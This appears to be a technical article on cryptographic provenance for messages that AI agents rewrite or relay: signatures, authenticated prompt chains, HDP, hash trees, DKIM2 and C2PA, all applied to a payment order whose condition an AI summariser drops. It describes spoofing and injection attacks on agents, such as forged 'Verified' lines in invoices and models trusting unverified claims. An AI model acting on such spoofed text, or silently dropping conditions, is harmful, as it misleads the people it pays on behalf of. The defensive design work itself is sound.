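A signature that covers only the three lines would show that the manager once approved them, but it would not stop someone from using them again or somewhere else.

| Signed field | In the Delta message | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Text M, or its hash h | The three lines | An intermediary substitutes another text. |
| Sender and key number | The manager, key 7 | An impostor signs with a different key under the manager's name. |
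| Addressee | The accounts payable agent | Someone forwards the order to a second agent, which pays the invoice again. |
| Time of signing and expiry | Tuesday 8 December 2026, valid for ten days | Someone holds the order back and delivers it months later. |
| One-time number | N | Someone delivers the same order twice to the same agent. |

The time of signing also shows which Friday the manager meant. If a relay holds the message over the weekend, the recipient can see on Monday that the manager signed on 8 December, so the Friday in line 3 was 11 December and has already passed.

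The one-time number works only if the recipient keeps a record of which numbers have arrived. Ghosh requires that this record survive restarts and that all copies of an agent share it, because two copies with separate records could each pay the invoice once. The recipient can delete a number once the order that carried it expires, which keeps the record short.

The AI shouldn't fill in any of these fields. In Ghosh's design, an agent writes the body of a message and passes it to a separate signing service, which holds the keys. The service sets the time and the one-time number, and refuses to sign unless the named sender is the agent making the request. This shows which agent sent the message, but the agent can still submit any text. For the manager's own signature, the service must therefore sign only what the manager has approved on a screen the AI can't alter.

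Ordinary code should also attach the record, because a summariser may delete a signature at the foot of an email as clutter. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) sets a similar rule for systems that store information for several users. Models may transform content but may never generate, select, parse or rewrite the identifiers that show where it came from. The system withholds any model output that has missing or extra identifiers.

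The easiest attack is to remove the signature. Signatures don't protect a recipient who also pays on unsigned orders, so an order without a valid signature has to wait until someone has checked with the manager.

### When the AI has to rewrite the text

The intermediary can sign M′ with its own key. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026), the software that runs an agent signs a hash of every text the agent releases. An investigator can then establish which company's system sent the exact words "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday", but the signature doesn't show whether those words match the manager's order.

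A signature that tolerates small edits is unsuitable for a payment order, because 5,000 and 50,000 differ by one character. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) shows how to turn any standard signature scheme into a "robust" one that still verifies on texts close to the signed text. That suits the paper's purpose of tracing lightly edited text back to the model that wrote it.

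So the exact original must remain available, which can be done in three ways. The simplest is to attach it in full. The Delta message is under 150 characters, so there is little reason to do anything else.

For a forty-page contract, or a text that only some recipients may read, the sender can attach a signed hash of the document and a link to it. The recipient opens the link, hashes the document and compares the result with the signed hash. The server's operator can't replace the document unnoticed, but can take it offline. People in a hurry won't click the link, so software should fetch the document before it releases any payment.

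The third arrangement is a signed chain, which suits work that passes through several agents. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, call their version authenticated prompts. Each instruction that an agent derives from an earlier one carries the text and signature of its parent, the instruction directly before it, and of the root, the user's first request. Here is how the Delta message might travel:

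- P0, the root, is the manager's three lines.
- P1, from an orchestrator, reads "Check with Priya about Delta's delivery, then settle the invoice" and carries P0.
- P2, from a second agent, reads "Settle Delta's invoice by Friday" and carries both P1 and P0.

Anyone who receives P2 can read line 2 in the root and see that P2 has lost it. The chain doesn't grow with each step, because an instruction carries at most its own text, its parent's and the root's. The drawback is that P3 would carry P2 and P0 but not P1, so a recipient holding only P3 would need to fetch P1 to find out which agent dropped the condition. A draft email standard called DKIM2 goes further and records each change.

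Authenticated prompts also carry a policy, a list of what the instruction allows and forbids. A derived instruction allows only what its parent allows and inherits everything its parent forbids. If their limits differ, the stricter one applies. For example, if the policy of P0 caps the payment at 5,000 euros, an agent that writes 50,000 into P2 still can't spend more than 5,000. A policy can also require a signed confirmation that an earlier step happened, which would suit Priya's delivery check.

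Someone has to write that policy first, which Rajagopalan and Rao call the biggest limitation of their approach. If the policy for P0 leaves Priya out, the signatures will protect the incomplete policy throughout the chain. In their design, the agent, not the user, also signs the root. That signature proves only what the agent recorded as the request, so a channel for payment orders should have the manager's key sign the root instead.

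They report detecting every attack in six categories with no false alarms. But the paper lists only one representative attack per category and defers the full evaluation to a later version, so the evidence is weaker than that result suggests. Rajagopalan also works for the company behind the platform they tested. The defence against attacks that gradually rephrase a request is an optional model that scores how far an instruction has drifted from the root, and the paper classes this layer as advisory.

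### Who authorised what

The Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP) is a signed record of how a person's request passed from agent to agent. Dalugoda introduced it in *HDP* (2026). The current specification, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

The record begins with the user's request, if possible in the user's own words. Each agent that handles the task then adds an entry, called a hop, summarising how it understood the task. For the Delta message, the record might contain the manager's three lines, then "Shorten the request for the payments agent", then "Pay Delta's invoice by Friday". An auditor who reads the entries in order can see that the last one no longer mentions Priya.

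The issuer, a system acting for the manager, signs every part with its key k:

- s₀ = Sign(k, C(request and its details))
- s₁ = Sign(k, C(s₀, hop 1))
- s₂ = Sign(k, C(s₀, hop 1, s₁, hop 2))

Because s₂ covers hop 1 and its signature, editing hop 1 later breaks both s₁ and s₂. But if someone deletes hop 2 along with s₂, everything that remains still verifies.

A valid record is good evidence that the issuer recorded this request from this person, followed by these hand-overs. It is weaker evidence about the agents, because they sign nothing. An agent that appears in the record may never have agreed to the hand-over or known about it. The record also doesn't prove that any payment took place.

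The issuer's signature proves almost nothing about whether the agent preserved the order's meaning. An agent that has misread the order can summarise its work as "Pay Delta's invoice as instructed", and the issuer will sign that summary like any other. Dalugoda's draft therefore recommends that a component outside the agent's control, such as the gateway to its tools, observe the agent's actions and write the entry.

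HDP's purpose has also changed. In Dalugoda's original paper, agents checked the record before acting and rejected it if it had expired or came from another session. The October 2026 draft removes those checks and forbids services from granting or refusing anything because of an HDP record. The reasoning is that a second access control system gives attackers another way in, and that its refusals can look like faults to the first system. Once Delta had the money, HDP in its present form would help the manager find out who lost Priya's condition, but holding the payment would take a different mechanism.

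A stolen key can also produce false records of delegation. For example, a thief with the payments agent's key could sign an entry stating that the manager's orchestrator asked for a payment. Liu and Yu compared three ways of linking such entries. Two require only the receiving side's signature, so they accept the forgery. The third also requires the signature of the side that delegated the task, so the forgery fails unless the thief has both keys.

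Even a genuine signature from an honest company doesn't make a statement true. If a relay adds "Priya has confirmed delivery" and signs it, the recipient learns only who wrote the sentence. Ghosh's protocol requires evidence from someone other than the agent. Here, that would be an entry made when Priya answered, in a log the agent can't write to. In a test with 712 false messages of 16 kinds, recipients using the protocol accepted 10, while models of six existing agent protocols accepted between 504 and all 712. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the false messages, so the test probably overstates the protocol's advantage.

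All 10 failures involved statements that had been true but were out of date. For example, if Priya confirms delivery on Wednesday and discovers on Thursday that the boxes are empty, Wednesday's record still passes verification.

### Why the check has to run outside the model

Even if every correctly signed message has a line such as "Verified: from the manager" above it, the model can't safely trust all messages with that line, because a supplier can type the same line into an invoice.

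Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe this problem in general terms. If a model decides how far to trust a message from its text alone, an attacker who can produce the same text as the real sender receives the same trust. Adding more labels doesn't help as long as the attacker can write those too. The solution is to use a code that depends on a key the attacker doesn't have, and to check it outside the text.

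Their experiments show that such trust exists and that an unverified claim can gain it. They gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, sometimes with the words "my calculator showed" and sometimes with "I believe the answer is". All nine accepted the wrong answer more often when the user mentioned a calculator, by a median of 17.6 percentage points, although they had only the user's word that there was one.

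Another of their results suggests that telling the model about a failed check may not be enough either. On logic puzzles, models correctly rejected a proposed solution when they judged it on its own. When the same solution was then suggested to them while they were solving the puzzle, they adopted it in 93 to 100 percent of cases. The puzzles had exact answers and the models had at most 70 billion parameters, so a current payments agent may well behave better. But nobody needs to rely on that if ordinary code verifies the signature and withholds the payment tool whenever verification fails.

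Rajagopalan and Rao place their check before the tool runs. The model can propose any payment, but code first looks up the caller's public key, verifies the signature and applies the policy. If any of these steps fails, the code refuses the call.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that a system can retrieve a sentence and cite it correctly even though the sentence is no evidence of consent. The manager may have signed a note last month saying that Delta always delivers on time. A model might accurately quote this genuine note as a reason to pay, but the note doesn't authorise the payment or replace Priya's confirmation.

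### Removing a line without breaking the signature

Unlike ordinary signatures, redactable signatures let anyone remove parts of a signed message without the signer's help and still show that the signer signed the rest (*Modification tolerant signature schemes*, 2022).

Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022), in *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, develop a close relative for news articles. A reader can quote part of an article and derive a signature for the quotation without the newspaper's private key. The method uses a hash tree, in which each hash combines the two below it. For the Delta message, with L1, L2 and L3 as the three lines and ‖ meaning "followed by", the manager's software computes five hashes:

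- a₁ = H(00 ‖ L1)
- a₂ = H(00 ‖ L2)
- a₃ = H(00 ‖ L3)
- b = H(01 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₂)
- r = H(01 ‖ b ‖ a₃)

The software then signs r, the root of the tree, together with the usual fields for sender, addressee, time and one-time number.

Now an intermediary removes line 2. It sends lines 1 and 3, states that they were the first and third of three, and includes the hash a₂ in place of the missing text. The recipient's software computes a₁ and a₃ from the lines it has, combines a₁ with a₂ to get b, and combines b with a₃ to get r. The signature on r is valid, so lines 1 and 3 are exactly as the manager wrote them. The software also knows that something stood between them, and can display this:

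> 1. Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros.
> 2. [removed]
> 3. If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first.

The recipient can't read line 2 but can see that it existed, and can ask for it before paying.

If the intermediary leaves out a₂ and presents lines 1 and 3 as the whole message, the recipient's software computes H(01 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₃), which doesn't match r. If it writes "It would be good to hear from Priya before you pay" as line 2, the new text has a different hash, so the root again doesn't match r.

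The prefixes 00 and 01 mark which hashes come from text and which come from other hashes. Without them, as Boyar and colleagues show, an attacker could replace two pieces of text with a single piece consisting of their two hashes without changing the root. The result would be gibberish, but it would carry a valid signature. The signed fields should also include the number of lines. Otherwise an intermediary that kept only line 3 could pass off b, which stands for two missing lines, as the hash of one.

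Some redactable schemes deliberately hide where the cuts are, which makes sense for a court file with a witness's name blacked out. Boyar and colleagues point out that hiding the cuts would do harm in a quotation, because readers need to see whether the quoted passages belong together. It would also do harm in a payment order, where a visible gap warns the reader that something is missing.

The size of the pieces matters a lot. News articles might call for a separate hash for each word, but that would be dangerous for the Delta message. Ignoring punctuation, the summary "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday" consists of words 1 to 8, 20 and 21 of the manager's 24. With one hash per word, it would be a properly signed quotation, and the only warning would be a few dots between "euros" and "by Friday". With one hash per line, no intermediary could produce that signed quotation.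 The sender can also put lines 1 and 2 into a single piece, so that nobody can pass on the order to pay without its condition.

A hash tree can verify cuts and quotations, because the remaining words are unchanged, but not a paraphrase or a translation, in which every piece is new. If recipients only need a shorter message, the channel's owner can have the AI select lines instead of writing new ones, and code can verify the result. If the AI writes its own sentences, someone has to compare their meaning with the original's.

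In 2005, Ateniese and colleagues proposed sanitizable signatures, which offer another kind of flexibility. The sender marks parts of a message as editable and names an editor, who has their own key. The editor can replace the marked parts without invalidating the sender's signature, but any change to the rest invalidates it. For example, the manager could let the accounts assistant fill in the invoice number while the limit and Priya's confirmation stay fixed.

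This works well for forms, but it doesn't solve the problem of paraphrase, because in the basic scheme the editor can put anything into a marked part. If the manager marks the whole of line 1 so that an AI can polish it, the signature will remain valid even if the AI changes the limit to 50,000 euros.

### Keys, drafts and adoption

Computing time is hardly an obstacle to signing. In Liu and Yu's test of a small workflow with several agents, adding signatures and checks raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. For a message of n pieces, the hash tree takes 2n − 1 hashes and one signature, and a laptop can compute hundreds of thousands of hashes per second.

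Managing the keys takes the most work. Dalugoda advises keeping private keys in a secrets manager or dedicated hardware, never in source code or configuration files. When someone leaves the company or loses a laptop, their key has to stop working everywhere. Someone must also control which public keys are added to the recipients' list. Liu and Yu assume a register with an admission check, and note that if anyone can enrol, recipients can't distinguish an impostor from a legitimate participant. The IT department can handle this within one company, but it is much harder between companies that have never dealt with each other.

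A permanent record of the original can also expose things the sender never meant to share. A chain that carries the user's first request may begin with the rough note the manager typed to an assistant: "Delta again. Pay up to 4,000, and make sure Priya checks, they've cheated us before." If the payments team forwards the finished order to Delta, the note goes with it. Starting the chain at the approved text and keeping earlier drafts on the manager's own machine prevents this.

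Sending only the hash of a private draft can still expose its text. An outsider who can guess all the wording except the amount can hash the sentence with each plausible amount until one matches. They can guess the removed line 2 in the same way, because its hash a₂ is still sent with the message. Ghosh guards against this by mixing a random secret value into each hash and revealing that value only to people who may see the text.

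Names cause a similar problem. Anyone who holds an HDP record can read it, and removing the manager's name from the record breaks the signature on the request. Dalugoda therefore recommends using a meaningless identifier instead of the name whenever the next agent doesn't need to know who the person is.

According to Dalugoda, the 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 deployed agent systems and found that only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Many of the outside agents that a new channel deals with will probably ignore or drop the signature, so signing is most useful at first where one organisation controls both ends.

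### Which algorithm to use

HDP, Ghosh's protocol, and Liu and Yu's prototype all use Ed25519, a fast and widely used signature algorithm. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break it, along with other cryptography of its older generation. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026 are a more immediate reason for caution. Their joint statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so Ed25519 could be among them, but NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected.

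For a new channel, the safer choice is therefore NIST's post-quantum signature standard, either alone or alongside Ed25519 with a rule that both signatures must be valid. The main drawback is size, since an Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and the smallest version of the NIST signature takes 2,420. That makes no difference to a single email, but an HDP record with ten hops contains eleven signatures. Together they would grow from about 700 bytes to almost 27 kilobytes, while Dalugoda puts the whole record at 4 to 8 kilobytes.

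Whichever algorithm is chosen, it should be easy to replace. Liu and Yu make both their signature algorithm and their hash function replaceable, whereas version 0.1 of HDP accepts only Ed25519. The signed record should name its algorithm, and each recipient should keep a list of acceptable ones, so that an attacker can't pick a weak one. Archives should also add newer signatures to their records before an old algorithm fails. Otherwise, if an algorithm fails in five years, anyone will be able to forge an order that appears to date from today.

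### The six distortions

The table compares two channels. In the first, the AI writes freely and the signed original stays attached to the AI's version. In the second, the AI may only select lines from a message signed line by line.

| Distortion | Free rewriting, signed original attached | Selection of signed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Visible if someone compares the two versions. | The software shows a gap at line 2. |
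| Changed value | Visible if someone compares them. | Verification fails. |
| Changed force | Visible if the person comparing notices the softer wording. | Verification fails. |
| Added instruction | Visible if someone compares them, since the new line has no counterpart. | Verification fails for the new line. |
| False sender | Verification fails, if the recipient got the manager's public key by a safe route. | The same. |
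| Wrong reading made before signing | Stays hidden. | Stays hidden. |

In the first channel, the signature alone detects only the false sender. For the four distortions above it in the table, the signature guarantees that the original is genuine, but a person or a program must compare the rewrite with it. A recipient who never opens the attachment will still pay Delta on Friday, as they would without a signature.

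The error in the last row stays hidden because the signature is valid for the misread text. The same can happen when software signs a list of requirements or a payment mandate that a model extracted from the message. If the software also signs the manager's own sentences, the recipient can at least check the extraction against them.

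## Recording each change so that the original can be rebuilt

A recipient who has the manager's signed three lines can see that Priya's confirmation is missing from a payment order. If the order came through a mailing list, a forwarding service and an AI summariser, the signed original doesn't show which of them removed it. To find out, the recipient needs each system to record its own changes. Email engineers are drafting a standard for such records, because mail systems have long altered messages after the sender's server signed them.

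### Why a footer breaks a signature

Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which dates from 2007, the sender's mail server signs hashes of the message body and of header fields such as From and Subject. Receivers look up the public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The signature identifies a domain, such as that of the manager's company, rather than a person.

Suppose the manager sends the Delta message to a mailing list for the accounts team, and the list adds an unsubscribe footer. The body no longer matches the signed hash, so the signature fails, as it would after any other edit. Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2024) point out in *DKIM2 Why DKIM needs replacing, and what a replacement would look like* that the recipient can't tell whether the message still means much the same or an attacker has replaced all of it. Under a related system called DMARC, a domain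 can ask receivers to reject mail that fails authentication, so the footer may stop a genuine order from arriving. Some lists avoid this by putting their own address in the From field, which hides who wrote the message.

In 2019, engineers began an experiment called the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), in which each intermediary recorded whether the message had passed authentication on arrival and signed that record. A receiver could learn that the manager's signature was valid when the message reached the list and that the list then changed something, but ARC had no way to record what had changed. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that receivers therefore had to decide which intermediaries to believe, and that most settled for short lists of trusted ones. It recommends retiring ARC and using its lessons in DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM.

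### What DKIM2 adds to a message

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) requires any system that alters a message to declare the change, normally with instructions for undoing it. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Version 09 appeared on 1 November 2026, and later versions may change the details below.

The draft defines two new header fields. One of them, Message-Instance, describes a single version of the message. It contains a version number, a hash of the header fields and a hash of the body. After an edit, it also contains a recipe for rebuilding the previous version. The sender's server creates version 1, and each system that changes the message adds a Message-Instance field with the next number.

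A DKIM2-Signature field describes one hand-over, giving the signing domain, the time, the sending and receiving addresses, and the latest version number at that point. Hand-overs are numbered separately from versions, so if the message is still version 2 at the third hand-over, the third system passed it on unchanged. Each signature covers all earlier signatures and all the Message-Instance fields so far. Those fields contain the hashes, so the signature also protects the text. Signers can use Ed25519, NIST's post-quantum algorithm or both, and can require both signatures to be valid.

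A recipe for the body lists steps that rebuild the previous text from the current one, from top to bottom. A "c" step copies a range of lines from the current text, and a "d" step supplies lines as data. Current lines that no step copies are left out. A "u" step is for data in unusual character encodings.

### Three recipes for the Delta message

After the mailing list has added its footer, the body has four lines:

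> 1. Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros.
> 2. Pay only after Priya confirms delivery.
> 3. If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first.
> 4. To leave the accounts list, write to its owner.

To undo the change, software copies lines 1 to 3 and leaves out the footer. In the draft's notation, where "b" stands for the body, the recipe is:

`{"b":[{"c":[1,3]}]}`

Now suppose that a system deletes only the line about Priya. The manager's third line becomes line 2 of the current text, so the recipe copies current line 1, supplies the missing line and copies current line 2:

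`{"b":[{"c":[1,1]},{"d":["Pay only after Priya confirms delivery."]},{"c":[2,2]}]}`

Finally, an AI replaces the whole message with "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday". No complete line survives, so there is nothing to copy. The recipe has to supply all three lines:

`{"b":[{"d":["Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros.","Pay only after Priya confirms delivery.","If she has not confirmed by Friday, ask me first."]}]}`

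For a full paraphrase or a translation, a recipe therefore just carries the original. An earlier proposal counted characters instead of lines, so it could have reused part of the AI's sentence. In 2024, Gondwana, one of the draft's authors, suggested copying by line because mail systems often change line endings, which makes a character count wrong.

Recipes for real emails often need more data than these examples suggest. Copy steps can only move forward through the current text, so if an AI moves the last line to the top, the recipe has to supply at least one line as data. An HTML email may hold a whole paragraph on one line, so if the AI changes one word, the recipe has to supply the entire paragraph. The hashes and recipes also apply to the message as encoded for sending. If the encoding is base64, which turns text into a long string of letters and digits, deleting a few words near the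 top can change every line below.

### Checking backwards

Suppose the mailing list adds its footer, and a forwarding service then deletes the line about Priya. The message now has three versions.

| Version | Made by | Body | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's company | The three original lines | None |
| 2 | The mailing list | The three lines and a footer | Copy lines 1 to 3. |
| 3 | The forwarding service | Lines 1 and 3 and the footer | Copy line 1, supply the line about Priya, copy lines 2 and 3. |

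The recipient's software starts with the version it received:

1. It checks the latest signature and compares the message with the hashes for version 3. It also checks that the signed addresses match the actual delivery.
2. It applies the recipe for version 3, which restores Priya's line, and compares the result with the hashes for version 2.
3. It applies the recipe for version 2, which removes the footer, and compares the result with the hashes for version 1.
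4. It checks the earlier signatures, each against the fields that existed when the system signed.

The message passes only if all of these checks succeed and no signature was more than 14 days old on arrival. The recipient then has the manager's exact words and knows that the forwarding service deleted the condition.

The forwarding service can't misreport what it received. If its recipe supplied "Pay only after Priya has seen the invoice", the rebuilt text would not match the hash for version 2, and the message would fail verification. It would also fail if the service changed the text without declaring the change.

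But a recipe made entirely of data can turn any text into any other. For example, a shopping list could arrive with a recipe that rebuilds the Delta message. A successful rebuild therefore proves that the original is genuine, but not that the current text represents it fairly.

*A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* (Moccia, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this while old and new systems coexist. An intermediary keeps an old message with a valid DKIM signature from a trusted domain and attaches a recipe that turns a new, unsigned message into the old one. The recipient's software finds a valid signature and may treat the message as one the trusted domain has just sent. DKIM2's own signatures are harder to reuse because they cover the time and the addresses.

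### When a system declares a change but not how to undo it

Systems that can't or won't reveal the previous text can set the body recipe to null to indicate that the body has changed and that the recipient cannot rebuild the earlier version. This option exists only for the body, so every change to a signed header field needs a real recipe.

A message with a null recipe can't pass full verification. The recipient's software reports a permanent error, and the recipient's policy determines what happens next. Clayton and colleagues expect null recipes mainly where the recipient has a contract with the system that made the change, such as a security gateway that removes dangerous attachments. Without a prior arrangement, the recipient's system must not forward the message to another system.

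Even with a null recipe, the latest signature identifies the domain that declared the change, and the header still contains the signed hash of the manager's original body. The recipient can ask the manager for the original, compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. For a payment order, the sensible policy is to hold the payment until this check is done.

Null recipes may be common. Moccia reports that Philip Guenther of Proofpoint, a company that sells security gateways, called reversibility "the opposite of a goal" for its customers. A gateway that has removed a virus shouldn't include the virus in a recipe. An AI summariser seldom has such a reason to withhold the original, so whoever runs the payment channel can require it to supply the original every time.

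### Complexity, size and privacy

Moccia proposes making body recipes optional. Many mail operators add security features through plug-ins. A plug-in that signs outgoing mail receives only the finished text, so to write a recipe it would need a saved copy of the message as it arrived. Keeping that copy requires shared storage, which small providers and universities may struggle to run. Software must also decode and process recipes written by strangers, some of them hostile. On a server that handles 50,000 messages a second, one extra millisecond of processing per message would occupy 50 processor cores.

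In 2024, Gondwana had already answered the general complaint about complexity, arguing that the method was not that complex and was worth the effort because it shows which domain wrote each part of a message. Later versions of the draft also address some of the risks by forbidding duplicate field names in recipes and allowing a recipient's software to reject a recipe as too complex, though they set no fixed limits on complexity.

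The storage problem is smaller for an AI rewriter than for a mail plug-in because the rewriter has both the old and new texts at once. Ordinary code can compare them, write the recipe, test that it restores the old text, and then discard the saved copy.

Moccia also argues that recipes add little to security. A recipient who trusts an intermediary needs only a signature showing that it handled the message, and listing an untrusted intermediary's changes doesn't make them safe. That reasoning suits deciding whether to accept an email, but it fits AI rewriting less well. The manager may trust the summariser not to steal but still doubt that it keeps every condition, and the recipe lets someone check for honest mistakes of that kind.

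The recipe for a long text may not fit in the message header. The recipe for the paraphrased Delta message takes only 212 characters in base64. But by Moccia's figures, the mail server Sendmail by default allows 32,768 bytes for all header fields together, and about ten pages of replaced text would fill that. A server might then cut off the recipe or reject the message. For a long contract, a link to the original and a signed hash are more practical. Deleting an attachment saves no space if the recipe has to contain it.

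A recipe can expose private remarks, as can a signed chain that begins with the manager's rough note. If an assistant deletes a private remark before forwarding the order to Delta, a full recipe still includes it, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) therefore recommends a null recipe when later recipients should not see the earlier text. Moccia adds that deleting personal data from a signed recipe breaks the signatures, and that nobody can recall the copies other people have stored.

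A null recipe keeps the remark private, but it would also hide Priya's condition. That is another reason to keep private remarks out of the signed order.

### Identifying a malicious editor

DKIM2 does not stop an intermediary from making a harmful change and declaring it correctly. If a clerk at a forwarding service adds "Use Delta's new bank account, shown below" as line 4, the recipe for undoing it is to copy lines 1 to 3, the same as for the harmless footer. If the other checks succeed, the message passes verification, because verification covers undeclared changes and the delivery path but not whether a declared change is harmless.

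The working group discussed this problem in April 2025. *Malicious Modification* (Smith, 2025) describes an attacker who subscribes to a political party's newsletter, replaces the donation links, records the changes properly and sends the result to a list of victims. Clayton replied that the attacker's signature identifies who made the change, so receivers can lower the attacker's reputation rather than the party's. The protocol cannot determine whether a change is malicious.

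Smith was not satisfied, because attackers acquire many identities and discard them after use. Knowing who sent the last fraudulent message often doesn't help with the next one, and victims may notice nothing until they have lost their money.

Smith's objection is strong for email from the open internet. It is weaker inside a payment channel where the owner has approved three intermediaries by name, because a dishonest supplier can't easily return under a name that isn't on the list. Even there, the owner may find out who altered a message too late to recover the money, so the recipient's software has to check the declared changes before paying and hold any order in which an intermediary has altered an amount, a condition or a bank account.

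The sender can't rely on a request to leave the message alone either. Earlier drafts included a "donotmodify" flag, but version 07 removed it.

### Edits that DKIM2 doesn't record

Herr tells senders to apply DKIM2 signatures only at the last step before a message leaves their systems. If an AI assistant inside the manager's company shortens the order before then, the short text becomes version 1, and no recipient can rebuild the three lines from it. The draft allows version 1 to include a recipe for earlier changes, but recipients have no earlier signed hash to check the result against. A message from the manager to a colleague may never leave the company's systems, so it may never receive a DKIM2 signature.

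A system on the route may also not take part, and Herr notes that the recipient can't directly see that its signature is missing. If that system changed the text, the hashes no longer match, but the record doesn't show which system changed it.

The recipient's summariser usually runs after delivery. Suppose all three lines reach the inbox intact and pass verification, and the mail app then displays "Pay Delta by Friday" above them. DKIM2 has verified the email but not the summary. The record covers the summary only if the summarising tool saves its own version with a hash, a signature and either a recipe or the original.

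### A record for chat and agent messages

Chat systems and agents can use the same idea without copying the email format. A record of the shortened Delta message could contain:

- **The new text:** "Please pay Delta's invoice, up to 5,000 euros, by Friday."
- **The source:** the manager's three lines in full, with the original signature.
- **The editor:** the summariser, identified by its own key.
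- **The task:** shorten the message.
- **The hand-over:** from the summariser to the accounts payable agent, with the time and a one-time number.
- **The signature:** made with the summariser's key over everything above.

Each agent needs a separate key because a domain signature would show only that some system at the company made the change. Email receivers find keys in the DNS, but a chat system needs its own register of which key belongs to which agent. Listing the agent's task helps a reader judge the edit. For example, an agent told to correct spelling should not have removed a condition.

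Agents also combine messages, but DKIM2's numbering doesn't allow for this because each version has only one predecessor. An orchestrator might write a single brief from the manager's order, Delta's invoice and a note from Priya. The brief's record has to include or link to all three, with a hash of each. Otherwise a recipient who finds a bank account in the brief can't tell whether it came from the manager, the supplier or the orchestrator.

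As with the signature, ordinary code should write this record, saving the exact input before the AI sees it and the exact output afterwards. If an agent returns a message without a record, the next system should treat it like a null recipe and hold any payment.

### The six distortions

For this comparison, every system after the first signature keeps a full record, and the recipient rebuilds the original before paying.

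| Distortion | What the record contains | What the recipient can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The deleted lines, as data | The missing text and the domain that removed it |
| Changed value | The old line 1, with 5,000 euros | Which domain raised the limit to 50,000 |
| Changed force | The old line 2, "Pay only after Priya confirms delivery" | Who changed the wording, though someone must still notice that an order became advice |
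| Added instruction | A recipe that leaves out line 4 | Which domain added the bank account, but not whether the account is genuine |
| False sender | A signature from the domain in the From address | A forged company address fails, but the manager's name at another domain can pass, as can a colleague misusing the company's systems |
| Wrong reading made before signing | The misread text, as version 1 | Nothing about the misreading |

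If the altering system uses a null recipe, the recipient learns only that this domain changed the body. The recipient then has to ask the manager for the original to identify any of the first four distortions.

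## Attaching provenance to text with C2PA and watermarks

A DKIM2 record is attached to an email, so copying the payment order into a chat or a shared document loses the record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded, publishes a standard for records attached to the content. People use it mostly for images, audio and video, but since December 2025 it has also covered plain text. A text watermark is a statistical signal in the choice of words, so it doesn't depend on a separate record that could be lost.

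### What a manifest contains

Suppose the manager writes the three lines in a notes app that supports C2PA. The app attaches a manifest, which is a signed provenance record. The table follows version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (2026). Everything in the table is part of the manifest except the trust list, which belongs to the recipient's software.

| Part | What it is | For the Delta message |
|---|---|---|
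| Assertions | Individual statements about the content | A hash of the three lines |
| Actions | An assertion that lists what the software did | "Created" |
| Ingredients | Assertions that link to source material | None yet, but an AI tool that shortens the order can list the three lines here |
| Claim | A list of the assertions, with a hash of each | The notes app's list |
| Claim signature | A digital signature over the claim | Made with the notes app's key |
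| Trust list | The certificate authorities that the recipient's software accepts | Includes the authority that certified the notes app |

A tool that later changes the text leaves the old manifest in place and adds its own, which becomes the active manifest. It can remove some assertions from the old one, such as a statement containing the manager's name, as long as it declares the removal. No tool may remove the content hash or the list of actions.

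The signature on the Delta message identifies the notes app, not the manager. Since version 2.0, C2PA's own trust list has covered hardware and software rather than people. If the manager types a name into an author field, the app should list it among the "gathered" assertions, which the signer does not vouch for. An impostor with the same app could therefore produce an equally valid manifest. To prevent this, a company can issue the manager a personal certificate and add its own certificate authority to the trust list its recipients use.

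A standard C2PA claim has no field for an addressee, so the channel must still include the addressee, expiry date and one-time number found in an ordinary signed order. C2PA version 2.3 accepts only certificates signed with RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519, none of which is post-quantum. Using NIST's newer post-quantum standard therefore requires a separate signature.

### Hard and soft binding

The hash in the manifest is a hard binding, which matches only the exact content. A soft binding is a fingerprint or watermark that still matches after small changes. A fingerprint is a value computed from the text so that similar texts have the same or similar values.

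Soft bindings help recover a lost manifest. If a chat program strips the manifest from the Delta message, software can compute the text's fingerprint and search an online manifest repository for a match. But a version with a limit of 50,000 euros might well match the same fingerprint. The hard binding then has to show whether the text is the one the app signed, because C2PA forbids using a soft binding for that.

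### Three places to put a manifest in text

Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification defines three methods for attaching provenance to text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers all three. Encypher sells provenance services and wrote C2PA's text specification.

In plain text, the manifest becomes a string of invisible characters at the end of the message. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a plain or a coloured heart. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of the manifest into one selector. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add 5,000 invisible characters to a payment order of fewer than 150 characters.

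According to docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for one implementation, software removes these characters before it computes the hash. It also puts accented letters into a standard form. The specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible.

In structured text such as source code, configuration files and Markdown, the manifest or a link to it goes in a comment or header section, which readers normally ignore. It sits between the markers `-----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST-----` and `-----END C2PA MANIFEST-----`. The hash covers the bytes exactly as stored, so changing a line ending makes the hash check fail.

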